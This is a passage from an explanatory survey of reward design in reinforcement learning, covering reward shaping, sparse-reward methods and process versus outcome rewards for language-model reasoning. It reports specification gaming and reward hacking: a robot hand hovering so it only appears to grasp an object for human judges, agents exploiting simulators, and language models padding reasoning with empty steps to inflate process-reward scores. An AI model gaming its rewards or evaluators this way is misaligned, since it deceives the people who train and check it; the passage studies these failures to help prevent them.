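*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) presents the boat as a case of badly designed reward shaping. In OpenAI's own account, however, its researchers adopted an existing score that had seemed a good enough substitute for a finishing reward, rather than adding hints to a correct one. The case therefore doesn't meet the strict definition of conflation, but the loop works in much the same way, because the boat can keep hitting targets that reappear indefinitely but can finish a race only once.

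The block-stacking robot is a clearer case of designers adding intermediate rewards. In Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, a simulated arm had to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another within 150 steps. When only a finished stack earned a reward, the arm never learned the task. Popov and colleagues then tried several combinations of these rewards:

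| Stage | Reward |
|---|---|
| Fingers close to the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |
| Moving towards the first brick | rises smoothly from 0 to 0.125 |
| Holding the first brick and moving it towards the second | rises smoothly from 0.25 to 0.5 |

With the rewards for lifting and stacking, the arm learned to grasp the brick, but slowly. A distance-based reward for reaching the brick made it learn this much faster, but the arm still didn't learn to stack. It learned the whole task only when the reward also depended on the distance between the bricks.

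During this work, Popov and colleagues wanted the arm to grasp and lift the first brick, but it learned to flip the brick over instead. They had calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which is high off the table when the brick lies upside down. Lifting the brick would have been a sensible intermediate step to reward, but the designers measured it in a way that let the arm earn the reward without lifting.

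Popov and colleagues mention another failure that is closer to the three-state task. An agent that had picked up the brick didn't stack it, because the reward for grasping would have stopped before the reward for stacking began. With the final rewards in the table, holding the brick earns at most 0.5 per step and a finished stack earns 1, so the optimal policy is to stack unless time has almost run out. An agent that keeps holding the brick under those rewards has failed to learn the optimal policy. In the three-state task, staying in the intermediate state is optimal under the altered reward, so more training would only reinforce it.

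### Rewards for driving

In the boat and brick cases, strange behaviour revealed the mistake. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) looked for mistakes in the reward functions themselves. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied ten of them in detail, usually by corresponding with the researchers.

In at least 13 of the 19 publications, the car was rewarded for how it drove as well as for the results. One reward function encouraged the car to stay near the centre of its lane, another to pass other vehicles, and another to steer straight at all times. Such habits often go with good driving, but not always. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues studied eight of these 13 publications in detail.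 None of the eight explicitly separated these shaping rewards from the task's own reward or discussed whether shaping left the best policy unchanged.

Knox and colleagues also compared a trip in which the car drives successfully until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. They could estimate the returns for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of these gave the higher return to the trip that ended in a crash.

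Suppose a car earns a reward of 1 for every metre it drives and loses 400 if it crashes. On a one-kilometre trip, driving halfway and crashing earns 100, while staying parked earns 0. Raising the penalty to 600 makes staying parked better than driving halfway and crashing. But driving is still better than staying parked if the car averages more than 600 metres between crashes.

Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even distance for the published reward functions. Even under the most cautious of the nine, a car would earn more reward by driving than by staying parked if it crashed 2,000 times as often as they roughly estimate drunk 16- to 17-year-old drivers do in the United States. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. A designer might worry that a realistic crash penalty would teach an inexperienced agent never to move. Knox and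 colleagues suggest starting training with a small penalty and raising it to its proper level as the agent improves.

These comparisons show which behaviour earns more reward, but the trained cars may behave differently. The low crash penalties are a separate problem from conflation, since a car can earn too much for legitimate progress even if its designer adds no other hints.

### How experts choose rewards

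All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they designed their rewards had used trial and error. They trained an agent, watched what it did and adjusted the reward until they were satisfied. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 expert practitioners, 92 per cent of whom had designed their most recent reward function this way.

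Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people design rewards in one-hour sessions. All had training or research experience in reinforcement learning, and most were doctoral students. The task took place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

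A reward of 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry would have matched the score exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97 per cent of participants added shaping. Booth and colleagues compared the best policy under each submitted reward function with the best policy for the real score. The reward functions led to equally good behaviour in 83 per cent of cases when food and water were in adjacent corners, but in only 47 per cent when they were in opposite corners.

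One participant chose these rewards:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The best policy under these rewards is to keep drinking and never eat. An agent that stays at the water and drinks earns 0.3 on most steps, while one that walks to the food may become thirsty on the way and earn −1 per step. This is true even though the rewards look reasonable as a ranking, with being neither hungry nor thirsty best and being both worst.

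Most participants (83 per cent) reasoned by ranking how good it was to be in each state. Only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards accumulate or that it matters how often the agent visits a state. Booth and colleagues identify this as the main cause of the faulty rewards. Their finding suggests how experts come to confuse reward with value. It's natural to rate a state partly by what it makes possible, which is a judgement of its value. If that rating is used as the reward, the agent collects it again at every step it stays in the state.

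Trial and error also led participants to choose rewards that suited particular algorithms. Of the 22 participants who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easier layout, 15 had tried another that performed much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions with Q-learning. The functions' rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07. In tests of 107 functions that participants had written, the plain reward for not being hungry worked best for both PPO and A2C.

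These results come from one small grid task with a known score, so they don't measure how often faulty rewards survive in larger projects, where designers have more time to notice them. But the participants made these mistakes even though the grid had only a few dozen squares and they had only four numbers to choose.

### Outcome rewards can be wrong too

Designers who reward only the outcome can't make an intermediate step too attractive, but they still have to define the outcome. Krakovna and colleagues use the Lego task to show how easily designers can get that definition wrong. A brick's bottom face may be high because the brick is upside down, so the designer also has to require that its top face is above its bottom face. The brick must also line up with the other brick. If one condition is missing, an agent may earn the full reward without building a stack.

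If people judge the outcome, designers don't have to write down every condition, but people can be wrong. In an experiment by Christiano and colleagues, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. Agents can also exploit faults in the simulation. One simulated robot was supposed to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues expect such problems to become more serious as learning algorithms improve, because a stronger algorithm can find loopholes that a weaker one misses.

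*Defining and characterizing reward gaming* supports this with a theoretical result about pairs of reward functions, such as a true reward and a proxy. It calls a pair unhackable if a change of policy that raises the expected proxy return never lowers the expected true return. If the agent can use any policy, including ones that choose actions at random, two reward functions that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. The paper also shows that useful unhackable pairs exist when the agent is limited to a finite set of policies. The result applies to outcome rewards as much as to intermediate ones, but it doesn't show whether training will find policies that raise the proxy return while lowering the true return.

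Rewarding only the final outcome does prevent one kind of failure, in which an agent collects a reward repeatedly within an episode, as the boat did with its targets.

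## How have agents learned long tasks from sparse rewards?

An agent rewarded only for the final outcome has to reach that outcome and work out which actions led to it. Most of the methods that have made this possible change something other than the reward, such as the opponent, the record of past attempts or the size of a single decision.

### Self-play and search

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. It received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and nothing for capturing pieces. In a 100-game chess match in 2017 against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish examined 70 million.

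Self-play solves much of the exploration problem. A beginner that plays only grandmasters loses every game, so the results contain almost no information. In a game without draws, an agent playing an exact copy of itself wins about 50 per cent of the time, and this rate holds as it learns because the copy improves equally fast. At that rate, each result provides a full bit of information.

Search does much of the credit assignment. AlphaZero's network takes a position and produces a probability $p(a)$ for each move $a$ and a value $v$, its prediction of the game's result. Before moving, the program uses both to explore possible continuations, and it returns most often to moves that lead to good positions. The share of visits that goes to each move, $\pi(a)$, is usually a better guide than $p(a)$ because it takes the opponent's replies into account. After the game ends with result $z$, training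 reduces

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a) \log p(a)$$

plus a small term that limits the size of the weights. The first part improves the prediction of the result, and the second moves the network's probabilities towards those of the search.

Suppose the network gives a sacrifice a probability of 10 per cent, but the search visits it in 600 of 800 continuations. The training target for that move is then 75 per cent, even if the program later loses through an unrelated blunder. Each game therefore provides a separate target for every move as well as a single result. The search can produce these targets because the rules of chess let the program return to the same position and try another move. But the targets depend on the value predictions, which are learned from wins, draws and losses.

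*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in games, says AlphaZero was the first to show that a game program could be both general and strong. DeepMind's next system, MuZero, learned its own model of each game instead of using the rules to search, and also played Atari games.

### Hand-made rewards in Dota 2

OpenAI also used self-play for Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base, but added many intermediate rewards. A game lasts about 45 minutes and requires about 20,000 decisions, compared with around 80 moves in chess. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the resulting system, OpenAI Five. It beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019 and then won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games against members of the public.

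Each hero received a reward of 5 for winning the game, 6 when its team destroyed a barracks, −1 for dying and 0.006 for each unit of gold it gained. Early in the game, 833 units of gold were worth as much to a hero as victory. To limit the harm this could do, the program subtracted the opposing team's average reward, so the two teams couldn't both gain by peacefully collecting gold. It also reduced every reward except the one for winning by 40 per cent per ten minutes of play, because heroes become so powerful late in the game that rewards from that phase would otherwise have dominated training.

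Berner and colleagues modelled these rewards loosely on potential-based shaping, but note that its guarantee doesn't apply. The gold reward, for example, breaks the guarantee because a hero that spent or lost its gold kept the reward for gaining it.

They also trained a smaller version on wins and losses alone, which required raising the discount factor from its usual 0.9993 to 0.99996. A result 20,000 steps away has less than a millionth of its full weight at the usual factor and 45% at the higher one.

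The researchers were surprised that the agent learned to beat a hand-written program consistently. It reached 155 on a skill scale where random play scores 0 and a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80 per cent of games. The hand-written program scored about 100. The agent needed much more experience than agents trained with the full set of rewards. It also played worse at the start of games than near the end, as one would expect if credit fades with distance from the result.

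The version that beat the world champions scored 254, but it had trained for ten months on far more data, so the experiment doesn't show where the sparse reward would have stopped working. Berner and colleagues describe the additional rewards as important for successful training, but their comparison shows that an agent could learn competent play without them, given considerably more experience.

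### Turning failures into successes

A robot arm learning to push a box has no evenly matched opponent to ensure that it succeeds often. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way for it to learn from its failures instead. The paper's example is a row of bits, each 0 or 1. The agent flips one bit at a time and receives a reward of −1 per step until the row matches a target.

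Suppose the agent should turn 00000 into 11010 but ends at 01001. Every step has earned −1, but the episode still shows how to reach 01001. The agent's network takes the goal as an input, so the program can store the episode a second time with 01001 as the goal and recalculate the rewards, which turns the last step into a success. This is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions do. The learning algorithm must be able to learn from actions chosen for a different goal, as Q-learning can.

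DQN solved the task only for rows of up to 13 bits, but with relabelling it solved rows of up to 50 bits, which have about $10^{15}$ possible states.

Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated arm to push a box, slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, and pick up a box and hold it in the air. The only feedback was whether the object was at the target. The standard algorithm solved none of the three tasks, but with relabelling it solved all of them almost perfectly. To learn the third task, the arm needed to start half its training episodes with the box already in the gripper. On a physical robot, the resulting policy succeeded in two of five attempts, and in all five after retraining with small random errors in the box's position.

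The best substitute goals were positions the object reached later in the same episode. Relabelling also helped when the real target never changed, though agents learned faster when it varied.

Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried replacing the success reward with several shaped rewards calculated from the object's distance to the target. Contrary to the usual expectation, the arm then learned none of the tasks, with or without relabelling. In some runs it learned not to touch the box. A clumsy push often moves the box the wrong way, so an agent that can't yet control the box avoids a penalty by leaving it alone. They also point out that the shaped rewards measured distance throughout the episode, while success depended only on whether the object ended up close enough to the target.

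This result is evidence against simple distance rewards but not against shaping in general. Andrychowicz and colleagues removed the success reward instead of adding a potential to it, so they didn't test the method that Ng, Harada and Russell had proved safe. The Lego-stacking arm did learn from intermediate rewards, though its designers needed a more elaborate set.

Researchers still use relabelling. *Preliminary Tests of the Anticipatory Classifier System with Hindsight Experience Replay* (2026) combines it with a learner that stores explicit rules about what its actions do.

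### Looking for the unfamiliar

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player earns no points until reaching the first key, which requires climbing ladders, jumping over gaps and avoiding a skull. DQN scored zero on it in 2015. Researchers responded by giving agents a bonus for novelty. The simplest bonus is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of times the agent has visited a state, so the hundredth visit earns a tenth as much as the first.

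Counting works poorly when almost every screen is slightly different. Random network distillation, which Burda and colleagues published in 2018, measures familiarity with two networks. The first has fixed random weights and turns each screen into a list of numbers. The second is trained to predict those numbers on the screens the agent has seen. Its error is large on unfamiliar screens and shrinks as they become familiar, so the program uses the squared error as the bonus. Agents with this bonus averaged 8,152 points on Montezuma's Revenge. PPO without it averaged 2,497, and an average human player scores 4,753.

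A novelty bonus disappears once collected, so an agent may use up the bonuses near a junction, explore one branch and then have no reason to go back for the other. Go-Explore (Ecoffet et al., 2019) avoids this by keeping an archive of places the agent has reached, grouped by low-resolution versions of the screen. It picks a place from the archive, restores the game to that point and explores from there with random moves. Once it has found high-scoring routes, a second phase trains a policy to reproduce them despite random disturbances. On Montezuma's Revenge, the average score was over 43,000, and over 650,000 when the archive also used human knowledge of the game, such as which room the character was in.

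In the corridor with the key, an agent choosing actions at random finds the ten-step route once in 59,049 attempts on average. Being able to return to cell 4 with the key in hand reduces the problem to two five-action searches, which take an average of 243 attempts each, or 486 in total. This saving requires restoring a saved state, which is possible in a simulator but not with a physical robot. In a version published in 2021, Ecoffet and colleagues instead trained a policy to travel back.

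In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57, which used novelty bonuses and adjusted how much they counted, became the first agent to exceed the human benchmark on all 57 standard Atari games. But novelty bonuses reward unfamiliar states whether or not they are closer to the goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues argue that such bonuses can't solve the bit-flipping task, because 40 bits give about a trillion states and nearly all of them stay unfamiliar. On their robot tasks, a bonus for rarely visited states led to some progress on sliding and none on the others. In recent robot experiments by Tsao and colleagues, rewarding a robot for resembling its past successes worked better than random network distillation, a novelty bonus that was one of the baselines.

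### Rewards selected by match results

In 2019, Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents to play capture the flag in the video game Quake III Arena. The only goal was to win the match, but each match lasted five minutes and involved thousands of decisions. The researchers therefore gave each agent its own internal rewards for events such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent, and used match results to set the size of those rewards.

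Training had two loops. In the inner loop, each of 30 agents learned by reinforcement learning from its own internal rewards. In the outer loop, agents that lost too often copied the networks and internal rewards of stronger ones, with small random changes to the rewards. After about 450,000 matches per agent, the researchers held a tournament with 40 human players. Pairs of agents captured on average 16 more flags per match than pairs of humans.

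The outer loop provides a check that hand-written rewards lack. If an agent's internal reward for picking up flags is so high that the agent neglects winning, it loses matches and a better agent's rewards replace its own. This check requires a population of agents and works only as fast as match results accumulate.

*Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with An Assistant Reward Agent* (Ma, Sima and colleagues, 2024) uses two learners instead of a population. One proposes an extra reward for each action, and the other chooses actions and learns from the task's reward plus these proposals. The first learner trains only on the task's own reward, so it should learn to propose rewards that lead to success. Ma and colleagues report better results than random network distillation and five other methods on ten simulated control tasks that give a reward only for meeting the objective. They have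 no proof that the two learners will settle on a good policy together.

### Choosing subgoals instead of single moves

Each of these methods still has the agent explore one action at a time. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google, changed what counts as an action. The agents moved through a grid world or controlled a simulated four-legged robot, and had to visit coloured locations in a given order. They received a single reward, only if they completed the whole sequence.

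Kobayashi and colleagues first trained a network to predict expert agents' next actions on easier tasks. The training data contained no rewards and did not label the experts' destinations. Even so, simple classifiers could identify the current destination from the network's internal activity.

They then froze this network and trained a second one, the metacontroller, to steer it by altering activity in its middle layers. The metacontroller had to reproduce the experts' behaviour while passing little information to the first network. It learned to hold one setting until the agent reached a location and then switch to another, although it was never given the points at which the destination changed. Each setting amounts to an instruction such as "go to blue".

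In the final stage, the agent used reinforcement learning to choose among these settings instead of individual movements. If a task has four stops, each in one of eight colours, a random search over destinations has $8^4$, or 4,096, sequences to try, while a random search over individual movements has vastly more.

The test tasks required longer sequences in new orders. Sampling individual actions from the pretrained network succeeded about once in a million attempts. At that rate, only about one in 125,000 groups of eight attempts contains a success, and GRPO learned nothing. Reinforcement learning on the internal settings reached a high success rate, while every alternative still failed after a million episodes.

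One of the failures separates exploration from credit assignment unusually clearly. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a metacontroller that had to choose a new setting at every step. It found the reward fairly often from the beginning, but training didn't improve it. They attribute the full method's better results to credit assignment, because that method makes only a few decisions per episode and each receives a larger share of the credit.

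The tasks suited the method because their designers had built them out of subgoals. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore urge caution about the size of the advantage, and they leave larger models and language model reasoning to future work.

### Sparse and dense rewards on robots

Dense rewards usually speed up learning, but the policy that learns fastest isn't always the best one at the end. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, compared three reward schemes for a simulated two-jointed arm that had to move its fingertip to a target:

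| Scheme | Reward at each step | End of the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding | minus the distance to the target, or +1 inside it | after 1,000 steps |
| Contact | +1 inside the target, otherwise 0 | after 1,000 steps |
| Minimum time | −1 | when the fingertip reaches the target and almost stops |

The arm learned fastest with the guiding reward and slowest with the minimum-time reward, but the trained policies ranked in the opposite order. Over 30 runs per scheme, minimum-time policies reached the target about three times as fast on the easier version of the task and twice as fast on the harder one, and they stayed inside it longer. Even when Vasan and colleagues scored all policies by the guiding reward, the minimum-time policies did about as well on the easier version and better on the harder one.

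Training with the guiding reward found worse policies even when they were scored by that reward, so a mismatch between the reward and the task doesn't explain the poor results. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause, because the schemes also differ in when an episode ends and whether the arm has to stop. The advantage of minimum-time policies was much smaller on two physical robot arms, where they were only marginally faster.

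Tsao and colleagues give the agent an extra reward for actions typical of past successes. This is meant to speed up learning while still leading to a policy that is optimal for the sparse reward. They prove that in a deterministic environment, any policy that is optimal for the combined reward is also optimal for the sparse reward alone. In such an environment, an action that once led to success from some state can do so again, so encouraging the agent to repeat it doesn't lead it into a dead end.

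Robots trained this way succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on each of three tasks with a physical arm. With only the outcome reward, the robots did not improve on two of the three. On simulated kitchen tasks, the method succeeded about 90 per cent of the time, while the alternatives made no progress. Learning was also faster when the classifier compared successes with failures only, rather than with a mixture of successes and failures. When the robot started from scratch with 200 successful demonstrations, the method did no better than an older one that imitates demonstrations and ignores the outcome.

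The proof doesn't quite cover these experiments, because it compares actions at the same step of different episodes, while the robots used a single classifier for all steps. A robot could therefore earn extra reward by waiting in a promising position, much as an agent in the three-state task does. The high final success rates suggest that this wasn't a serious problem.

### When a sparse reward is enough

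Vasan and colleagues found that they could predict before training whether a robot would learn from the minimum-time reward. They let the untrained policy move at random for 20,000 steps and counted how often it reached the goal. Robots learned better in settings where the untrained policy reached the goal more often, and the researchers considered an average of ten times enough. At that rate, about one in eight batches of 256 steps contains a success.

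They tested the rule on four physical robots that learned from camera images. With suitable time limits, the untrained policies averaged between 11 and 19 hits, and all four robots learned their tasks within about one to four and a half hours of movement. One arm averaged 13 hits when attempts ended after six seconds but fewer than eight when they lasted thirty, because a long attempt can leave the arm stuck in a useless position. A designer can therefore sometimes make a sparse reward workable by restarting attempts more often, without changing the reward.

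An agent that can make more attempts in a given time can start learning from rarer successes. If one attempt in a million succeeds, a robot that tries every six seconds would wait 69 days on average for its first success. A thousand simulated copies running at the same speed would take 100 minutes. If that is still too slow, the agent needs another source of successes, such as an evenly matched opponent, substitute goals, saved states or a policy pretrained on demonstrations.

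The metacontroller that switched at every step showed that reaching the reward is not enough. The learner also needs a way to connect success with particular decisions. AlphaZero used search for this, and the Google agents made only a few decisions per episode. The Dota 2 agent with the win-or-lose reward had neither advantage and compensated by playing more games.

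## Do language models need rewards for reasoning steps?

A language model usually writes out its reasoning before it answers a maths problem, so a developer can score each step as well as the result. But models have learned to solve competition maths problems with rewards for only the final answer. Step scores have been most useful for choosing among finished solutions and for catching solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. They are harder to use as rewards in training, because a model can learn to write steps that score well without solving the problem.

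### Outcome and process reward models

An outcome reward model, or ORM, reads a problem $q$ and a complete solution $x$ and estimates the probability that the final answer is correct. A process reward model, or PRM, scores each step $x_t$ in the light of the steps before it. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines them as

$$p = \text{ORM}(q, x) \qquad\qquad p_t = \text{PRM}([q, x_{1:t-1}],\, x_t)$$

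An outcome reward model (ORM) is easy to train on problems with known answers. A language model writes many solutions, a program compares each final answer with the correct one, and the ORM learns to predict whether a solution's final answer is correct. A process reward model (PRM) needs a label for every step, and no simple program can tell whether a reasoning step is sound.

People can supply these labels. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to find the first major mistake in a solution. A major mistake is a step that contains false information or that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct answer. All steps before it count as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect.

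*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the annotators with repeated attempts to finish a partial solution. If a model writes eight continuations from the end of step 4 and six reach the correct answer, step 4 scores 0.75. If only two of eight succeed from the end of step 5, that step scores 0.25 and is probably a mistake. Eight attempts give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 0.15 when the true rate is 0.75. Even so, a solution with twenty steps needs 160 continuations. The 2024 work on automated supervision reduces this number by searching for the first error. It tests the middle of the solution, then searches whichever half contains the error in the same way, so about five tests, or 40 continuations, are enough for twenty steps.

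Annotators judge whether a step is correct, while continuations estimate how likely the model is to succeed from there, which is a value in the sense of reinforcement learning. A false step may therefore get a high score if the model later corrects it, and a correct step may get a low one if it leads into a difficult calculation. *LeanPRM* (2026) instead gets step labels from Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and uses them to train a verifier for proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose.

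### A first comparison on grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems whose answers are whole numbers. Their most outcome-based method sampled 96 solutions per problem from a 70-billion-parameter model, trained the model to imitate those with the correct final answer, and repeated the cycle. Their most process-based method trained the same model to imitate complete solutions written by people. In tests, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem and gave its most common answer.

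The outcome-trained model got 23.5 per cent of the final answers wrong, almost the same as the other model's 22.3 per cent. The outcome method needed far less human input, one to four tokens per question instead of hundreds. But when annotators read solutions with correct final answers, they found mistakes in 19.8 per cent of those from the outcome-trained model and 11.4 per cent of those from the other.

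In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. The outcome-trained model correctly calculated 3 × 2 = 6 and 6 × 2 = 12, but between these steps it wrote that the man "goes out 6 face masks every day". A reward for the answer 12 reinforces this sentence along with the arithmetic.

The table shows the results Uesato and colleagues got after adding reward models. In each row, a reward model or a majority vote picked the answer from 96 solutions.

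| Training of the model | Choice of answer | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Correct final answers only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human solutions, then reinforcement with the ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
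| Human solutions, then reinforcement with the PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The ORM reduced faulty reasoning almost as much as the PRM, although its training labels covered only final results. On a sample of steps, its predictions matched the human step labels 85 per cent of the time and the outcome labels 77 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that it's easier for an ORM to learn to recognise correct steps than to work out the answer itself. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer.

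The effect of reinforcement is clearer when the model gives a single answer instead of choosing among 96. The model trained on human solutions got 41.1 per cent of problems wrong. Reinforcement reduced this to 35.0 per cent with final answers, 34.4 with the PRM and 31.2 with the ORM. The PRM was at a disadvantage because it had learned from only 1,560 labelled solutions. The figures for faulty reasoning are also imprecise, as they come from only 200 problems per model. The 19.8 per cent would be 7.9 if both annotators had to object and 31.7 if one objection were enough.

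### Better choices among finished answers

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. People rated 800,000 steps, from 75,000 solutions to competition problems in the MATH dataset, as positive, negative or neutral. A neutral step might be technically valid but a poor suggestion. The researchers mainly showed people wrong solutions that the current PRM rated highly. They estimated in a smaller experiment that this kind of selection made labelling 2.6 times as efficient.

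A fixed model then wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and each method chose one. The PRM's choice was correct on 78.2 per cent of problems, the ORM's on 72.4 per cent and the majority vote on 69.6 per cent. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the figures were 72.9, 63.8 and 61.3 per cent.

The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so the comparison wasn't quite fair. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, using the large PRM instead of human annotators to provide labels. Step labels still worked best. Outcome labels worked better when they came from the large PRM than from a program that checked the final answer, because the program also marks solutions as correct when they reach the right answer by luck.

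People labelled steps only up to the first mistake. Step labels therefore give the same information as an outcome label when a solution is correct, but when it is wrong they also show where the first mistake is. If that mistake is equally likely to be in any of twenty steps, its location provides $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3, bits of information, while a pass or fail label provides at most one.

Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not train the model that wrote the solutions on the PRM's scores. Their results are often taken as evidence that models should be trained with step rewards, but they did not test this. A model trained on the scores would produce more and more of whatever the PRM overrates, while a fixed model's mistakes don't depend on the PRM.

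*Math-Shepherd* used step scores in training, applying the PPO algorithm with a reward after each step. This raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9 to 84.1 per cent on GSM8K and from 28.6 to 33.0 per cent on MATH. Also using the PRM to select among several answers raised the MATH result to 43.5 per cent, a larger gain than the training had produced.

### DeepSeek-R1

The strongest case for outcome rewards came in January 2025 with DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero directly from a pretrained model, using GRPO, which gives every token of an answer the same credit. The reward came from simple rules. One checked the final answer to a maths problem or ran code against tests, and another checked that the reasoning was between the required markers, but none checked whether the reasoning was correct.

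On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent during training. Taking the majority vote of 64 answers per problem raised accuracy to 86.7 per cent. The starting rate helps explain why a final reward was enough. If a model solves each problem 15.6 per cent of the time, 74 per cent of groups of eight answers contain at least one correct answer to learn from.

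DeepSeek also tried process reward models and dropped them for three reasons. A single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Whether a step is correct is hard to judge, since automatic labels were unsatisfactory and human labels don't scale. A learned scorer also leads to reward hacking, so the developer has to keep retraining it. DeepSeek still found the models useful for ranking finished answers, but not useful enough in training to justify the extra computation. It gives no measurements for these failed attempts and cautions that they don't prove the approach can't work.

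Other work supports the complaint about labels. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that existing PRMs typically failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than general language models instructed to criticise each step. Yang and colleagues decided in 2026 not to train a PRM even for comparison, pointing out that a well-known series of PRMs for the Qwen2.5 maths models required about three million sampled solutions and complicated filtering.

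### How a model can exploit step scores

Reinforcement learning normally maximises a sum of rewards, but adding up the step scores rewards the model for writing more steps. For example, if a PRM gives 0.9 to every sound step, including steps that merely restate the problem, and 0.1 to a fatal error, then every extra step raises the total, even a fatal error.

| Solution | Sum | Product | Lowest score |
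|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, five steps | 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.9 |
| Correct, with five empty steps added | 9.0 | 0.35 | 0.9 |
| Wrong, nine sound steps and one fatal error | 8.2 | 0.04 | 0.1 |

The sum ranks the wrong solution far above the short correct one. The same flaw made staying put the best policy in Marklund and colleagues' three-state task. Empty steps also occur without any training on step scores. While collecting labels, Lightman and colleagues found solutions stuck in an endless run of neutral steps. They scored a solution by the product of its step probabilities, which avoids rewarding padding but penalizes long solutions even when every step is sound.

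*Stop Summation* (Cheng et al., 2025) identifies summing step rewards as the main reason models exploit process reward models (PRMs) in training. The method instead values each step by the lowest score from that step to the end of the solution. A chain of reasoning is only as good as its weakest step, and under this rule an extra empty step earns nothing. In the paper's experiments, training with the sum collapsed almost immediately, while training with the minimum reached about the same accuracy as training on checked final answers, in 30 per cent as many training steps.

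Scoring a solution by its lowest step reward can also be exploited, because a model that writes almost nothing makes no bad step. Cheng and colleagues got their best results when they added checks of the final answers for a tenth of the training problems, which reduces the reward for such evasion.

Uesato and colleagues had avoided padding in another way, by treating each step as a separate episode when they trained with a PRM. The model generated 96 candidates for the next step, the program kept the one with the highest score, and the model learned to imitate it. A step therefore couldn't gain from the scores of later steps, and a solution could have at most fifteen steps.

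In *Graph Reasoning Paradigm* (Liu, Ou and colleagues, 2026), a model writes its reasoning as a graph in which each step names the steps it depends on. A program scores the graph, for example by the share of steps that contribute to the answer. Simply adding this score to the reward for a correct answer could reinforce a well-organised wrong solution, so the method gives correctness priority over the graph score.

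Suppose two of eight answers are correct, with graph scores of 0.2 and 0.6. One wrong answer has a graph score of 0.9, and the other five have 0.3. If a correct answer earns 1 and the program adds the graph score, the average total is 0.65. The well-organised wrong answer has 0.9, so its advantage is +0.25 and training makes it more likely. Liu and colleagues instead compare graph scores only among correct answers or only among wrong ones:

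$$A_{\text{correct}} = (1 - \bar{r}) + \max(0,\; g - \bar{g}_{\text{correct}}) \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\bar{r} + \min(0,\; g - \bar{g}_{\text{wrong}})$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the share of correct answers, $g$ is an answer's graph score, and $\bar{g}$ is the average graph score of the correct or wrong answers. The well-organised wrong answer now has an advantage of −0.25 because it gets no credit for its good structure. The two correct answers get +0.75 and +0.95.

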